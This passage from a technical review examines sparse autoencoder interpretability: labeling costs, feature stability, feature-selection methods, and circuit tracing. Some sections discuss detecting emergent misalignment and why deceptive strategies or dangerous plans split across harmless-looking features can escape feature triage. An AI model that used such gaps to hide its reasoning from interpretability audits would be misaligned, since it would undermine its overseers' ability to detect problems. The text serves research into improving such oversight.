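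They also found a rough rule for how large a dictionary must be to include a given concept. They looked for features matching 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. In all three dictionaries, the chance that a concept had its own feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Labeling that many by hand would take about 9,300 person-years at a minute each, and using the agent would cost at least $390 million. Writing the labels in one step would cost $160,000 to $3.4 million at 2024 prices.

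This is a large extrapolation from concepts that are easy to count, and it may not apply to concepts like deception, which no single word reliably marks. A concept can also be present without having its own feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Extraction may become too expensive before one-step labeling does. Templeton and colleagues thought Claude 3 Sonnet quite likely had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding all of them in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model took. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters.

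A larger dictionary is not always more useful. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries with about a million features, but Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* generally recommends the ones with about 64,000 or 256,000. Choosing the 64,000-feature dictionary over the million-feature one reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 16.

### Different features from the same data

Retraining an SAE can require new labels even if the model and the training data stay the same, because a different random start can produce different features. Delisle and Tan found that 44% to 68% of features recurred, and they report that Paulo and Belrose found only 30% for Llama 3 8B.

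Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, got a more encouraging result. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M, a small open model, and paired each feature in one run with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the feature directions in the two runs, $n$ is the number of features and $M$ is a set of pairs, the consistency score is

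$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_M \sum_{(i,j)\in M} |\cos(a_i, b_j)|$$

The best SAEs scored about 0.80, but this is an average similarity, while the 30% and the 44% to 68% are shares of features that pass a threshold, usually a cosine of 0.7. Three pairs with similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55 average 0.80, but only two would count as recurring. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so an SAE trained for another purpose would probably score lower.

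Their experiments on artificial data suggest two reasons why runs disagree. When a dictionary had twice as many features as the data, each run recovered the true features well (0.95), but the runs agreed less with each other (0.77) because several learned features could stand for the same true one. When the dictionary had only a tenth as many features as the data, agreement fell to 0.60 because the dictionary didn't have room for them all. One dictionary can have both problems, with too many features for common subjects and too few for rare ones.

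On Pythia 160M, rare features were the least stable:

| Activations per million tokens | Matched features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

These results come from a dictionary of 16,384 features. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary has 12 million live features, about 730 times as many, and must include many more rare ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) also reports that dictionaries overlap less between runs when they are larger and more when they are trained longer. The 44% to 68% range may therefore be optimistic for a dictionary as large as Claude 3 Sonnet's.

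Researchers disagree about which kind of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues got their best results with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active for each token, and worse ones with the standard design, which penalizes total activation. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the standard design. Delisle and Tan found a particularly large difference among the 50 features with the largest ablation effects. On Pythia 160M, 96.5% of these recurred with the standard design and only 9% with TopK. On GPT-2, adding a penalty on total activation to a TopK SAE raised the share that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. These results are a reason to test the training method for stability before paying experts to label the most important features.

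The features that change may matter less to the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text. But across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found only a weak correlation between a feature's importance and its stability (0.11 to 0.19), so stability is a poor guide to which labels are worth keeping. Unstable features tend to lie within groups of directions that recur as a group, so one label for the group might still apply after retraining when labels for its members would not. Labeling groups would also take less work, but it would give less detail.

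### Carrying old labels over

The obvious way to reuse labels is to match each new feature to the most similar old one and copy the label if the two are close enough. Song and colleagues tested part of this idea by having an automated pipeline label matched features separately in each run, then asking a language model to rate the similarity of the two labels from 1 to 10.

| Similarity of the two directions | Pairs | Average similarity of the labels |
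|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

In this small dictionary, 83% of the pairs were in the top group, where the old label would usually be a good starting point. In the lower groups, the two labels in a pair had little in common. But the ratings are averages over only 20 pairs per group, and two similar labels can share a mistake. The ratings also don't show where in the wide top group copying a label becomes safe.

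Two features with similar directions can also be active on different texts, because the encoder determines when a feature is active. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) addresses this with a stricter test, counting a feature as shared only if the encoder and the decoder both match it to the same partner, each with a similarity above 0.7. It would be safer to copy labels only between features that pass this test, and then to run a new detection test on fresh text.

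Finding the best one-to-one pairs for large dictionaries is impractical. Song and colleagues needed a few hours for 65,536 features, and the time grows with the cube of the number of features, so 12 million would take about six million times as long. Letting several new features match the same old one avoids this problem, and Delisle and Tan found that doing so made almost no difference to their results for the most important features of GPT-2.

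Reusing labels is more worthwhile when people wrote them than when a model did. If 30% to 68% of 12 million features recurred, people would still need to label between 3.8 and 8.4 million. At five minutes each, that would take 178 to 389 person-years, instead of the original 556. For one-step automated labels, reuse would save at most about $28,000 at 2024 prices, and it would be simpler to generate them all again. Copied labels also need checking, and scoring labels costs more than generating them.

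Chat versions of an already labeled model are easier to label. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started with the original models' SAEs and trained them further on chat data. Each feature starts from its old direction, so its old label is a natural first guess. In earlier work they cite, this kind of transfer usually required replacing only a small share of features and kept the rest interpretable. People would still need to check a sample of the old labels, because chat training can change how a model uses a feature.

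This shortcut does not work for an entirely new model, because directions in two separately trained models are not comparable. Any matching would have to rely on which texts activate each feature. The Qwen team trained separate dictionaries for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and labels for one cannot simply be copied to the other by feature number.

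## Choosing which features people examine

Nobody can read 12 million features, so people need a way to pick the few worth their time. The selection method can miss an important concept because the SAE never extracted a feature for it, or because the method ranks that feature too low for anyone to see. If the SAE has features for a share $c$ of the important concepts, and the method catches a share $s$ of those features, people see only $c \times s$ of the important concepts. For example, if the SAE has features for 60% of the important concepts and the method catches 95% of those features, people see 57% of the important concepts.

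### What each method needs from people

There are seven common ways to select features:

| Method | Features it selects | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Label search | Those whose labels match a query | Words for the concept |
| Single prompt | Those most active on a chosen token | One text about the concept |
| Prompt sets | Those active on positive prompts but not on negative ones | Texts with the concept and similar texts without it |
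| Classifier | Those that best separate two classes of text | Labeled examples of both classes |
| Neighbors | Those whose directions are close to a known feature's | One relevant feature |
| Attribution | Those with the largest estimated effect on an output | A prompt and two outputs to compare |
| Model comparison | Those whose activity changes most between two versions of a model | Both versions and a set of texts |

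*Label search* takes the least work once the labels exist. Jiang and colleagues used it to sort and retrieve documents by a chosen property, such as tone, keeping only the features whose labels related to that property. The method gives wrong results where the labels are wrong, and it depends on what the dictionary's owner has published. The study used a dictionary of 65,536 features from the company Goodfire, but the researchers found labels for only 61,521. They suggest the others may be missing because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features". If so, a search for dangerous concepts would miss some of the relevant features.

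The other methods in the table, except model comparison, appear in the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues mainly used *single prompts*. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases involving "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. The right feature came first here, but the most active features on a prompt often have to do with punctuation, syntax or single words.

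*Prompt sets* filter out much of this clutter. The researchers kept features that were active on every prompt in a set and dropped any that were also active on contrasting prompts. This was especially useful for images, because some features are active on almost any image. Once they dropped the features that were active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the bridge feature ranked first for a picture of the bridge. People have to anticipate what might be confused with the concept, but a language model can help write the prompts. Claude 3 models wrote some of the sets, including examples of AIs pretending to be good.

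A strict filter of this kind can leave few features for people to examine. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) kept only features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and consistently active across different groups of prompts. This left 4 to 78 features per task, which one person could examine in a day at five minutes each.

A *classifier* uses more examples and can weigh features against one another. Templeton and colleagues fitted one to feature activity on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code, which led them to a feature for security vulnerabilities. A simpler rule, used in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), picks the features whose average activation differs most between the two classes. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared these approaches on neurons. The classifier chose better when it could pick only a few neurons,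 but the difference in averages generally started to do better at between five and ten. If this result carries over to SAEs, it favors a classifier when people can examine only a few features.

Both approaches need enough examples. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which matches features to the categories of a labeled dataset, leaves out categories with few examples because their scores vary too much. Rare dangers are likely to be in those categories.

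The *neighbors* of a relevant feature can lead people to related features, but people must first find that feature another way. The features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries are farther still.

### Starting from behavior instead of a concept

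The five methods described so far require someone to know what to look for. Attribution and model comparison need only an output or a change in the model, so they can reveal concepts that nobody thought to search for.

For *attribution*, Templeton and colleagues chose two possible next tokens and estimated how much each feature favored one over the other. If $x$ is the activation vector, $f_i$ the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ its direction, and $\ell$ the model's raw score for a token, the attribution is

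$$a_i = f_i\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\big(\ell_{\mathrm{answer}} - \ell_{\mathrm{alternative}}\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how the gap between the two scores responds to small changes in $x$. For the Kobe Bryant question, the answer was "Sacramento" and the alternative was "Albany". With some other alternatives, the method found features broadly related to trivia questions or geography, which may only have steered the model toward naming a city. People don't need to name the concept to use this method, but their choice of alternative affects which features they find.

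*Model comparison* is a natural choice when a model has started to misbehave after further training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers ranked features by how much the further training changed their activation on an evaluation that already exposed the bad behavior. They called this an unfair advantage, since auditors also want to find problems that no evaluation covers. When they used only examples from the training data that had caused the problem, the study's main feature ranked 58th out of about two million. A person working down the list could still reach it in under five hours.

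The ranking also depends on whether researchers look at increases or decreases in activation. The same group had first examined the features whose activation rose most. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several features related to a helpful assistant were among those whose activation fell most, so a list of increases alone would have missed them. The paper also causally links these features to good behavior.

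A feature's activation can change without the feature causing the change in behavior, so researchers usually treat ranking features by activation change as a first step. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses this ranking to narrow down more than 60,000 features before looking for those that contribute to the misbehavior. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses attribution to study misaligned outputs.

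People can also start from a model's mistakes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that lists how often a text classifier is wrong on the texts that activate each feature. Five PhD students tried the tool in a pilot study of its usability.

### How well selection works in tests

The most direct test of prompt-based selection is *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten AI agents 20 concepts, such as text in Portuguese or reports of clinical symptoms. For each concept, the agent had to find the best single feature among 131,072 in a dictionary for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The agent wrote its own positive and negative texts, looked up the most active features and measured the candidates. The researchers then compared its choice with a reference feature chosen by experts.

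The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for separating texts with the concept from texts without it, and the experts' features scored 98.9. These scores mean that a text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a contrasting text about 96% and 99% of the time, respectively. On steering, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8.

The steering gap doesn't necessarily mean that the agents judged features poorly. They could measure only activations during the search, so they couldn't directly tell which candidates would steer well. Some of the reference features also came from Neuronpedia's public steering presets, which probably favored the experts on this measure.

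Strong activation was not always a good guide either. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' choice (88.8 against 85.0). But it activated only modestly, and on Portuguese text its average position in the ranking of all features was about 49 times as far down as that of the experts' feature. A person who read only the top few features on a Portuguese prompt would probably have missed it.

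Testing more features didn't reliably lead to better choices. Gemini 3.8 Flash tested an average of 67 features per concept and scored 59.6 overall, while Kimi K3 tested 32 and had the highest score, 65.8. Tan and colleagues found that agents often designed good tests and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected a "cat" feature because it was also active on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", but on the Portuguese task it chose a feature that was more active on the English translation (4.50) than on the Portuguese text (3.81). A person comparing those two numbers would have caught the mistake in seconds, so interpreting test results is a good place for human review.

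Other tests are meant to find the features that steer best. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* that label scores are a weak guide to which ones do. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each SAE's average label score with how well its features steered. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, which means that, ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

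A better approach is to measure what a feature does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an output score, based on whether turning it up promotes the tokens that its direction would lead one to expect. Dropping features with low output scores improved steering more than dropping the same number at random. Wang and colleagues instead measure how much turning up a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. If $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and the sum runs over the $k$ most likely tokens, they compute

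$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

with and without the intervention, and select the features with the largest absolute difference. Steering scores were on average 53% higher than with the output score. Part of this gain may come from the procedure, since the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best. Among the selected features, the correlation between label scores and steering fell to about zero. For people who want to find influential features, then, a clear label is no reason to put a feature at the top of the list.

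Even a sensible ranking rarely gives the best set of features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared the top 100 features with sets that combined the top 50 with another 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of the partly random sets steered better. This shows that useful features lie just below the cutoff, but not that random selection is better, because with enough random draws a few sets would be expected to do better by luck.

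Selection can also require a lot of computation when each candidate has to be tested by generating output. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) reduces this computation for an image generator. Software marks where a concept appears in each picture, and the method ranks features by their share of the total activation there, compared with their share in regions marked for other concepts. It then looks for the shortest list, of at most 64 features, that lets a simple classifier reach 95% of the accuracy it would have with all of them. This takes about 2,000 to 9,000 times less computation than some alternatives, and Baker reports decent results for both adding and removing concepts.

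### Why a good filter still leaves too much to read

All of these methods face the same arithmetic when relevant features are rare. In an invented example, 1,000 of 12 million features matter. A filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

$$0.95 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 11{,}999{,}000 = 950 + 119{,}990 = 120{,}940$$

Only 0.8% of the flagged features are relevant. Reading all the flagged features at five minutes each would take about 10,000 hours, or more than five working years. For half of them to be relevant, the filter could flag only about one in every 12,600 irrelevant features.

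A second filter helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose it also catches 95% of the relevant features it receives. The table shows what happens if it wrongly passes 1% of the others, and what happens if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first filter and passes 20%:

| Procedure | Features to read | Relevant features among them | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
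| No filter | 12,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One filter | 120,940 | 950 | 10,078 |
| Two filters, unrelated mistakes | 2,102 | 902 | 175 |
| Two filters, overlapping mistakes | 24,900 | 902 | 2,075 |

Two filters that both depend on labels would probably share many mistakes. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) instead uses two different kinds of evidence. It ranks features by how much more often they are active on prompts for a task than on neutral prompts, and keeps the top 300. It then steers with each one and drops those that barely change the model's next-token probabilities. Ranking first also saves computation, because only 300 features have to be tested by steering instead of the whole dictionary. Templeton and colleagues often used attribution to decide which features to test by ablation for the same reason.

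A fixed cutoff, such as 300 features, keeps the reading manageable but limits what people can find. It may be enough for one narrow task, but in the invented example it would catch at most 30% of the relevant features, even with a perfect ranking.

Grouping similar features can also save time. If the 120,940 flagged features formed groups of ten, reading one from each group would take about 1,000 hours. If the 950 relevant features filled 95 of those groups, reading the rest of those 95 groups would take another 71 hours. But if each relevant feature were in a different group, reading one feature per group would find only about 95 of them, because the person would usually read one of the nine irrelevant features in the group instead.

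Real dictionaries are probably somewhere in between. Templeton and colleagues found that features with similar directions tend to have related meanings, but the groups are not always clean. The features around one for immunology formed clusters for weakened immune systems, specific diseases and vaccines, but also for legal and social immunity. The features around one for inner conflict covered different themes but formed no clear clusters. Reading several features from each group, including some near its edge, would be safer.

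People can estimate how many features a filter wrongly flags by reading a sample of the flagged ones. Estimating how many it misses is much harder, because in the invented example only about one unflagged feature in 238,000 is relevant. It is more practical to check whether the filter catches relevant features that people have already found by other means, though these may be easier to find than the rest.

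### Concepts without a feature

No filter can select a feature that isn't in the dictionary, and even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to cover only about 60% of the London boroughs. The true share may be higher, because the search could have missed some features. For each borough, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt and took the five features most active on the prompt's last token. Claude 3 Sonnet labeled these features, and a person judged whether any label specifically pointed to the borough. A borough would count as missing if its feature ranked sixth or lower, or had a vague label.

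Many of the gaps seem to be real, because chemical elements that came up often in the training text almost always had features, while those that came up rarely or not at all had none. By the rough rule that links frequency to dictionary size, a concept mentioned slightly less than once per 12 million tokens had an even chance of having its own feature in the largest dictionary.

This is a problem for rare dangerous concepts, because how often a concept appears in text has little to do with how much harm it could cause. The largest dictionary has a feature for biological weapons, which many people write about. A specific technique that appears in only a handful of documents probably wouldn't have one, even if the model had learned it. Deceptive strategies that people seldom describe could lack features for the same reason.

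Researchers may be able to fill some of these gaps by choosing different training text for the SAE. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept has to be common in the model's training text or in the SAE's to get a feature, because the two were very similar. If it has to be common in the SAE's text, adding documents about a known danger could produce a feature for it. But someone would have to think of the danger first, which gives up one of the main advantages of automatic extraction. Their SAE training text also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with people, so the SAE may have been especially likely to miss concepts that come up mainly in such conversations.

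A larger dictionary would cover rarer concepts, but not all of its extra features would be new discoveries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger SAEs may learn narrow combinations of existing concepts because this lets them use fewer features at a time.

Several features can also represent a concept together, as in Templeton and colleagues' New York City example. Triage can miss a dangerous concept that is split this way. A plan to release a pathogen in a subway, for instance, might appear as separate features for microbes, ventilation and public transport. Each label would be accurate and harmless, so a person reading them one at a time would have no reason to flag any of them.

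Methods that select several features at once are more likely to catch such a combination. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating concepts inside models, takes the 16 highest-scoring features for a concept instead of one. A classifier can also learn that three features matter only when they are active together, if it has a term for the combination and examples to learn from. Without such examples, people would have to look at which features are active together on a particular prompt.

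## Labeling circuits

A person who knows which features are active together on a prompt still has to work out what they compute. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The active features have labels like "ends in 6", "ends in 9", "sum ends in 5" and "sum is about 92", but someone could read all of these and still not know how the model gets to 95.

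The answer comes from the connections between the features. On one path, features for the two numbers' last digits activate a feature for "6 + 9", which promotes answers ending in 5. On another, features for the rough size of each number lead to a sum of about 92. Together, the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

### Finding a circuit automatically

Researchers traced the first circuits by hand, including one that GPT-2 uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, using coarse components such as attention heads, which move information between tokens. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues write in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* that automated methods have relied on either inefficient searches or inaccurate approximations. *Multi-Granular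 Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that many neurons inside supposedly important coarse components are irrelevant to the task.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features instead. One of their examples is how Pythia 70M makes a verb agree with its subject. They first chose a measure of the behavior, such as how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after a text $x$:

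$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x)$$

They then estimated how much each feature affects this preference. The model reads "The teacher", but one feature is set to the activation $a_{\mathrm{patch}}$ that it has for "The teachers". The feature's indirect effect is the resulting change in $m$:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\mathrm{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\mathrm{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

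Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, much as attribution does when it selects single features. A single gradient underestimated some effects in early layers, so they used gradients at ten points between the two activations. They estimated the effects of connections similarly, then dropped all features and connections whose estimated effects fell below a chosen threshold.

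Finally, they tested what was left. They set everything outside the circuit $C$ to its average value and measured how much of the behavior survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here each $m$ is an average over many texts, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything set to its average. A circuit that reproduces the full preference scores 1. The researchers also removed the circuit to see whether the behavior disappeared.

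Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behavior, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair because some of the nodes are error terms, which hold whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. These can carry a lot of information, and nobody can label them.

Human labeling also limits how much of a circuit gets explained. Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for one circuit so that they could manage to annotate it by hand. This left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, so the annotated circuit accounts for only about a fifth of the behavior. It does show one path that detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs, and another that carries that information past a clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like".

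The researchers also automated the choice of behavior by having software group texts that the model seemed to process in similar ways. This produced thousands of circuits, most of them unlabeled. In one group, the model always predicts "to", which looks like a single behavior. When the researchers annotated the circuit, they found one mechanism for phrases like "They were excited to" and another for phrases like "They asked us to".

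### SHIFT: reading 67 features to fix a classifier

Marks and colleagues used a circuit to repair a classifier with a procedure they call SHIFT. The classifier reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. The researchers deliberately trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could get every training example right by using gender instead of profession.

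Researchers computed the 67-feature circuit behind a profession classifier's accuracy. They interpreted each feature by looking at the texts that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they removed the feature. One feature was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words like "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. They kept another that was active on "nurse" and "RN". In total, they judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and switched them off.

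The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
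| After removal and retraining on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen automatically, using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The human judgments did as well as the automatic choice overall and better on the worst group, even though the automatic choice used labeled examples of male nurses and female professors. At five minutes per feature, reading all 67 would take under six hours.

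Human raters gave the 30 features in this circuit with the largest effects on the task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for random features and 36.0 for neurons important to the task. The researchers had planned to repeat SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

SHIFT doesn't require people to know in advance what the classifier is wrongly using. In this test, though, the people who judged the features had also set up the gender problem, so they knew what to look for. A person auditing an unfamiliar classifier might find the features harder to judge.

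EleutherAI later automated the naming of features in the same circuit. Llama 3 70B wrote labels for all the features, and EleutherAI scored the labels with detection and fuzzing. EleutherAI did not use these labels to choose features for removal, so its project doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be if a language model made that choice.

Vague labels could lead an automated judge to remove useful features. In this circuit, the explainer first described the output feature that promotes "her" and "she" as function words and punctuation. A judge with only that description would probably still remove the feature, since punctuation has nothing to do with profession. But it would also remove a feature that promotes nursing words if that feature had an equally vague label, which would make the classifier worse.

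### Grouping and naming by hand in attribution graphs

The circuits in Marks and colleagues' work usually summarize many texts, while an attribution graph covers one prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. It learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers from their inputs, and each feature can contribute to every later MLP layer. This makes it possible to calculate how strongly one feature directly drives another. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

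$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them. The connections into a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether it activates.

The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so software prunes it. The default settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behavior explained by 20%. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, stricter pruning had these effects:

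| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that the remaining graph accounts for, weighted toward influential nodes. A person who reads 27 nodes instead of 236 does nearly 90% less reading, but completeness falls by a third.

People then name the features, group them and test the result. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Grouping takes more judgment than naming, because it depends on what a feature does in the prompt being studied. For example, the model turns "The National Digital Analytics Group" into "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalization, but only the word's first letter matters here,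 so the researchers merged them into one group, called a supernode.

The researchers tried to automate the grouping of features by clustering those with similar directions or connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They acknowledge that manual grouping is labor-intensive and probably loses information. They didn't measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge.

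*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites Anthropic's companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for an estimate of one to two researcher-hours per graph. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) also gives about two hours for an experienced person. At one to two hours each, annotating the graphs for 1,000 prompts would take one person between seven months and just over a year.

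Interventions test whether the groups affect one another as the graph predicts. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in the addition problem, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same logic predicts 92. These tests are coarse because the researchers usually changed whole groups at once and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest.

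Even a well-labeled graph can leave out the important step. The researchers gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it correctly answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The method holds attention fixed, so it can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

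### Automating the grouping

Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to label and group the features. It wrote a label for each feature from five activating texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the rest in batches, and merged or dropped groups in a final pass. This cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

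The results were compared with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Groups | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
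| Automated, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favors the automated groups because it measures whether a feature's description fits its group, and GPT-5 mini grouped features by their descriptions. People may have grouped features by their role in the prompt, even if their descriptions differ. On the second test, which uses actual texts, the methods were practically tied.

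Patel and colleagues also used 100 questions with a known intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The automated pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two cases, and in the remaining one the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the groups the pipeline found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

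The pipeline does worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. It also ignores the connections between features and their positions in the prompt. This has little effect when the only task is to find "Texas", but it matters a lot for addition, where separate paths handle the last digit and the rough size.

In a further experiment, the pipeline annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each one was. The researchers read the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, features for rivers were active when the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", apparently because it was already preparing to name a river. The ratings saved people a great deal of reading, but the experiment doesn't measure how many interesting graphs GPT-5.4 missed among the other 990.

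Birardi and Paulo group features by how they behave across several prompts instead of by their labels. For the Dallas question, a language model writes a few related prompts about the same concepts. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role and name based on where it is most active. One feature looked like a detector for the word "is" on the original prompt. On the other prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so the rules named it "Say (capital)". A person who disagrees with a name can trace it to the rule that produced it.

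To test the groups, they suppressed those for one state, amplified those for Texas, and checked whether the model now answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states with automated Texas groups and for 38 with human ones. It worked for only six states with the most influential features, chosen without regard to meaning, and never with random features. People had annotated only the Dallas graph, so the groups for the other 49 states were automated in both comparisons. The test therefore shows only that the automated groups were about as good as human ones for one prompt.

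The results were less consistent on other subjects. Swaps succeeded for 72.8% of all pairs of states and 77.8% of pairs of book characters, but for only 41.7% of products and 18.9% of paintings. Swaps using random features succeeded at most 7.6% of the time, so the groups had some causal meaning in every case. Birardi and Paulo developed the method on the state capitals, however. For paintings, a person would still need to find out why most swaps failed.

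Two other approaches rely on how features influence each other. ADAG, a 2026 system, groups neurons by their attribution patterns, though *Circuit-Diff* (2026) points out that language models still write and score ADAG's labels. *Circuit-Diff* makes a factual edit and looks for features whose role in the graph changes, which could help people decide which groups to read first.

### How label errors accumulate

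An explanation of a circuit usually depends on several labels at once. Suppose a path from the prompt to the answer passes through $k$ features, and each label has a probability $p$ of being right. If errors are independent, the probability that all the labels are right is

$$P(\text{all right}) = p^k$$

| Chance that each label is right | 1 feature | 3 features | 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 24% | 9% |
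| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The first row uses the share of automated labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne found no fault with. That share is probably too low for this purpose, since Ameisen and colleagues found that even imperfect labels helped them find significant structure.

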